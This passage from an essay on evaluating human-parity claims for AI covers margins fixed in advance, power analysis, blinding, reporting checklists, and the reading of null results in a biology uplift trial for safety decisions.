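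People and models should have access to the same information, and the people should be able to use it as they normally would. Asking both the same questions doesn't guarantee this. *HumanVQA* tested people and 20 models on the same questions about pictures. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Even the second group averaged 61% on questions from V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, for which the published human score is 99%. The scores are only roughly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that participants couldn't enlarge the pictures.

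### How far evaluations comply

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge longer generated texts. Only about half included the guidelines for the judges or explained why the judges rated those particular qualities, even though the checkers gave credit for any information on a point. Most gave a sample size, but very few had used a power analysis to choose it. The papers cover all kinds of evaluation, not only parity claims.

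Human baselines have similar gaps. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of the 49 reports that gave a human baseline omitted the number of participants. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

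Experience in medicine suggests that a checklist improves what papers report more easily than it improves their reasoning. Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials*, examined 209 trials published in 2009. Although 94% stated a margin, only 24% justified it, and 21% drew a conclusion that was wrong or incomprehensible. A later review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, found that still only about half of the articles justified the margin.

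Readers also need evidence that researchers set the margin before they had the data. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* found a margin in 94.2% of publications from one group of trials, but in only 3.0% of those trials' original registrations. Among trials registered in 2022 and 2023, the share was still only 9.2%. Researchers on the other trials may have set their margins in time, but readers can't confirm that from the registry.

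Some AI researchers already follow the stricter practice. Developers often call a compressed language model "near-lossless", meaning almost as good as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tests such claims against a margin, and the study was registered with a commitment not to treat a non-significant difference as equivalence. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of five points in advance. It also compares AI systems with each other. One comparison passed, but another, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, would have passed only with a margin of seven points. The paper calls that result "near-parity". The seven-point figure is useful, but the comparison failed to show equivalence, and many readers will take "near-parity" for a pass.

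### One standard, in the order of a study

The table combines the four checklists and the failures in earlier tests into 13 decisions. Its right-hand column shows how the newspaper editor might make them for her council summaries.

| Stage | Decision | The newspaper's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Task | A 200-word summary written from the transcript |
| Before | Items | 300 ordinary meetings drawn at random, with the program's first attempt at each |
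| Before | Human comparator | Senior reporters with one hour per summary and no AI help |
| Before | Judges | 50 subscribers chosen at random, each reading about 30 meetings |
| Before | Question | "How good is this summary, from 0 to 100?" |
| Before | Margin | The program may score less than 3 points below the reporters |
| Before | Sample size | 1,500 comparisons |
| During | Blinding | No bylines, identical layout, random order |
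| During | Matched conditions | The same transcript and instructions for reporters and program |
| During | Attention checks | A few summaries with scrambled words |
| After | Interval | Average difference with a 90% interval that allows for repeated readers and meetings |
| After | Breakdown | Separate results for regular and occasional readers, and for short and long meetings |
| After | Data | All summaries and scores, without readers' names |

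The margin needs a reason that readers can examine. Suppose the editor knows from past surveys that subscribers start to cancel when scores fall by about five points. A margin of three points then leaves some room for error. For data labelling, *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one member of a group of human annotators with a model and bases the margin on how much agreement normally varies between human groups. This gives the margin a measurable basis, but careless annotators vary more, so they would widen the margin and make it easier for the model to pass.

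The required sample size depends on the margin. If the program is truly level with the reporters, and the spreads are those assumed in the editor's earlier calculation, a test with 1,500 comparisons would have about a nine in ten chance of showing that the program is less than 3 points worse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that includes a justification of the sample size, the smallest effect the test could detect, and the analyses the researchers planned in advance.

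The editor must also decide what to do with readers who fail the attention checks. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who stop taking their pills. Researchers can analyse all patients in their assigned groups, or only those who followed the instructions, and under the CONSORT extension they should report which they did. Only 42% of the trials that Schiller and colleagues examined reported both analyses. The editor should report results with and without the readers who failed the checks, and state in advance which analysis will determine the verdict.

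A breakdown can show that humans lead on one kind of item and machines on another, as in Microsoft's two halves. But smaller groups give wider intervals. For half of the editor's readers, the interval would extend about 2.2 points in each direction instead of 1.7. The program could then pass with that group only if it scored no more than about 0.8 points below the reporters. A breakdown is therefore better for finding problems than for establishing parity in every group.

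With these decisions made, a parity claim fits into one sentence:

*On [date], [judges], who [did or did not] know the source, answered [question] about [number and kind of items] and rated [system, version and method of selecting outputs] [difference] from [human comparator and working conditions], with a 90% interval of [range] and a margin of [size] fixed in advance.*

Suppose the company that sells the program announces, "Our AI now reports the news as well as human journalists." If the editor's test goes well, the company could write this instead:

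*In October 2026, 50 subscribers to a county newspaper, who did not know the source, scored version 2 of our program's first-attempt summaries of 300 ordinary council meetings 0.8 points out of 100 below summaries that senior reporters wrote in an hour, with a 90% interval from 2.5 points below to 0.9 above and a margin of 3 points fixed in advance.*

The new version no longer mentions "the news" or "journalists" in general, and it makes no claim about accuracy. To make one, the company would need the council clerk's count of correctly reported decisions, with its own margin.

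### When missing a capability is the costlier error

The assumption that the data must disprove depends on the decision being made. A company that advertises parity should have to prove that its machine is good enough. In a safety assessment, the developer has the opposite incentive, because a model that falls short of human experts may need fewer safeguards. The developer should then have to prove that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

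| Decision | Assumption until the data reject it | Source of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reporters with the program | The program is appreciably worse | The loss of quality that readers would tolerate |
| Advertise that nobody can tell the difference | People can tell | The success rate above or below guessing that would matter |
| Release a model without extra safeguards | The model gives dangerous help | The smallest increase in risk that would justify safeguards |

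A randomized trial shows how much a finding of "no significant difference" can hide. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to language models and the internet, and another 76 access to the internet only, then counted how many in each group completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The trial compares people with and without AI help, rather than AI with people, but the statistical question is the same as in a parity test.

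Four people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without access (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, the interval covers success rates from 1.6% to 17% with a model, so the result is compatible with models seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

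Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an increase, and they acknowledge that it had too little power. They had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A regulator might require safeguards if models doubled the success rate. The trial can't rule out a doubling, because even the 90% interval used for a one-sided test extends to a ratio of about 2.2. If models made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded either way, ruling out a doubling with a power of 0.8 would take roughly 365 people per group, nearly five times as many as the trial had. An outcome that 30% of people achieve would need only about 60 per group, so counting intermediate steps can help. Hong and colleagues counted them and found that a larger share of the people with models completed 21 of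 the 22 steps. Progress on a step is weaker evidence of danger than finishing, but this result makes it less plausible that the models gave no help.

In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits their figures well, the probability of at least a doubling is about 13%. Whether that is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Safeguards are worthwhile when

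p > F / (F + M)

Here p is the probability that the dangerous capability exists, F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from missing the capability. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and a probability of 13% justifies safeguards. If a miss does only five times as much harm, the threshold is about 17%, so 13% is too low. False alarms do harm because safeguards can block legitimate researchers and students. These harms are hard to estimate, but calling the result "no significant difference" avoids weighing them. The trial also can't set an upper limit for models released since 2025.

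Other parts of the standard also depend on whether the claim is meant to promote a system or assess its danger. A company advertising its program should test randomly chosen outputs, but a safety tester should look for the best the model can do with good instructions and tools, because a malicious user can try repeatedly and keep the best attempt. Comparison with weak translators makes a translation system look better than it is, while comparison with exceptional scientists can make a dangerous model look reassuringly "below expert level". If the worry is that a model could replace a scarce adviser, an ordinary competent specialist is the more relevant comparison.

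### Cost, speed and moving goalposts

A test like the editor's is affordable. Reading and scoring two short summaries takes perhaps three minutes, so 1,500 comparisons take 75 hours, or about $1,100 at $15 an hour. The 300 hours of senior reporters' time would cost far more. The objection about cost is stronger for longer work. In OpenAI's test of professional tasks, each comparison took more than an hour, so establishing parity within five points would require at least 857 hours of expert judging, even if the two sides were equal. Using a machine judge with a human-scored sample can reduce those hours. The analysis need not add much cost, because Arawjo provides free software that chooses suitable methods for small samples and corrects for the machine judge's bias. A company that still can't afford the test can make a smaller claim.

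Researchers often test models that are already old, so faster publication would not fully answer the objection that careful studies are out of date by the time they appear. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best publicly available model at the time of each test. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper had to estimate most of the test dates, and in the 746 papers that stated a date, the gap was only 3.52 points. The larger figure may be too high, or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models.

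Testers can collect the human work once and have judges compare it with the output of each new model. They should keep some items secret, because developers may otherwise train on them. This conflicts with releasing all the data, so a tester can publish the items from each completed round and save unused ones for the next. The report should also name the model, its settings and the date. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined stated when the test took place, and that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They propose a 13-item checklist to fix this.

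Defenders of parity claims also complain that critics raise the requirements whenever a machine succeeds. They are partly right, since Microsoft used the translation field's accepted method in 2018 and critics asked for more after seeing the result. But some new requirements test the original claim better, while others test a different claim. Microsoft claimed parity in translating Chinese news, so using news originally written in Chinese is a better test of that claim. Requiring the machine to beat the best translator in the country would test a harder one.

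Fixing the standard in advance constrains critics as well as those who claim parity. If the editor's program passes, a critic can't reject the result because a prize-winning journalist would have done better. Critics who say a machine is worse must also name their comparator and report an interval. Stricter tests don't always favor people. In Toral's re-test with translators and more context, the English-to-German system was still on par with the human translation under the 2018 definition.

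### What a smaller study can still claim

In the editor's original test of 100 comparisons, readers preferred the reporter's summary in 58 and the program's in 42. The 90% interval for the reporters' share runs from about 50% to 66%. She can't claim parity, but she can report those counts and say that a preference for the reporters much stronger than two to one is unlikely. That may justify a larger test or a trial run on minor meetings.

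A claim about what a program *can* do needs less evidence than a claim about what it usually does. Suppose 30 of 40 readers prefer a program's summary of one meeting to a reporter's. Chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.002), so the company that makes the program may say it has written a summary that most readers preferred. The company must also say how it chose the meeting, because if it searched through hundreds of meetings, it would probably find a result like this by luck.

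A company can also drop the comparison with people and report how often the output was good enough for a stated purpose. For example, "The clerk found no errors in 46 of 50 summaries" is useful to an editor who plans to check every summary anyway, and the company can make that claim without testing reporters or setting a margin.
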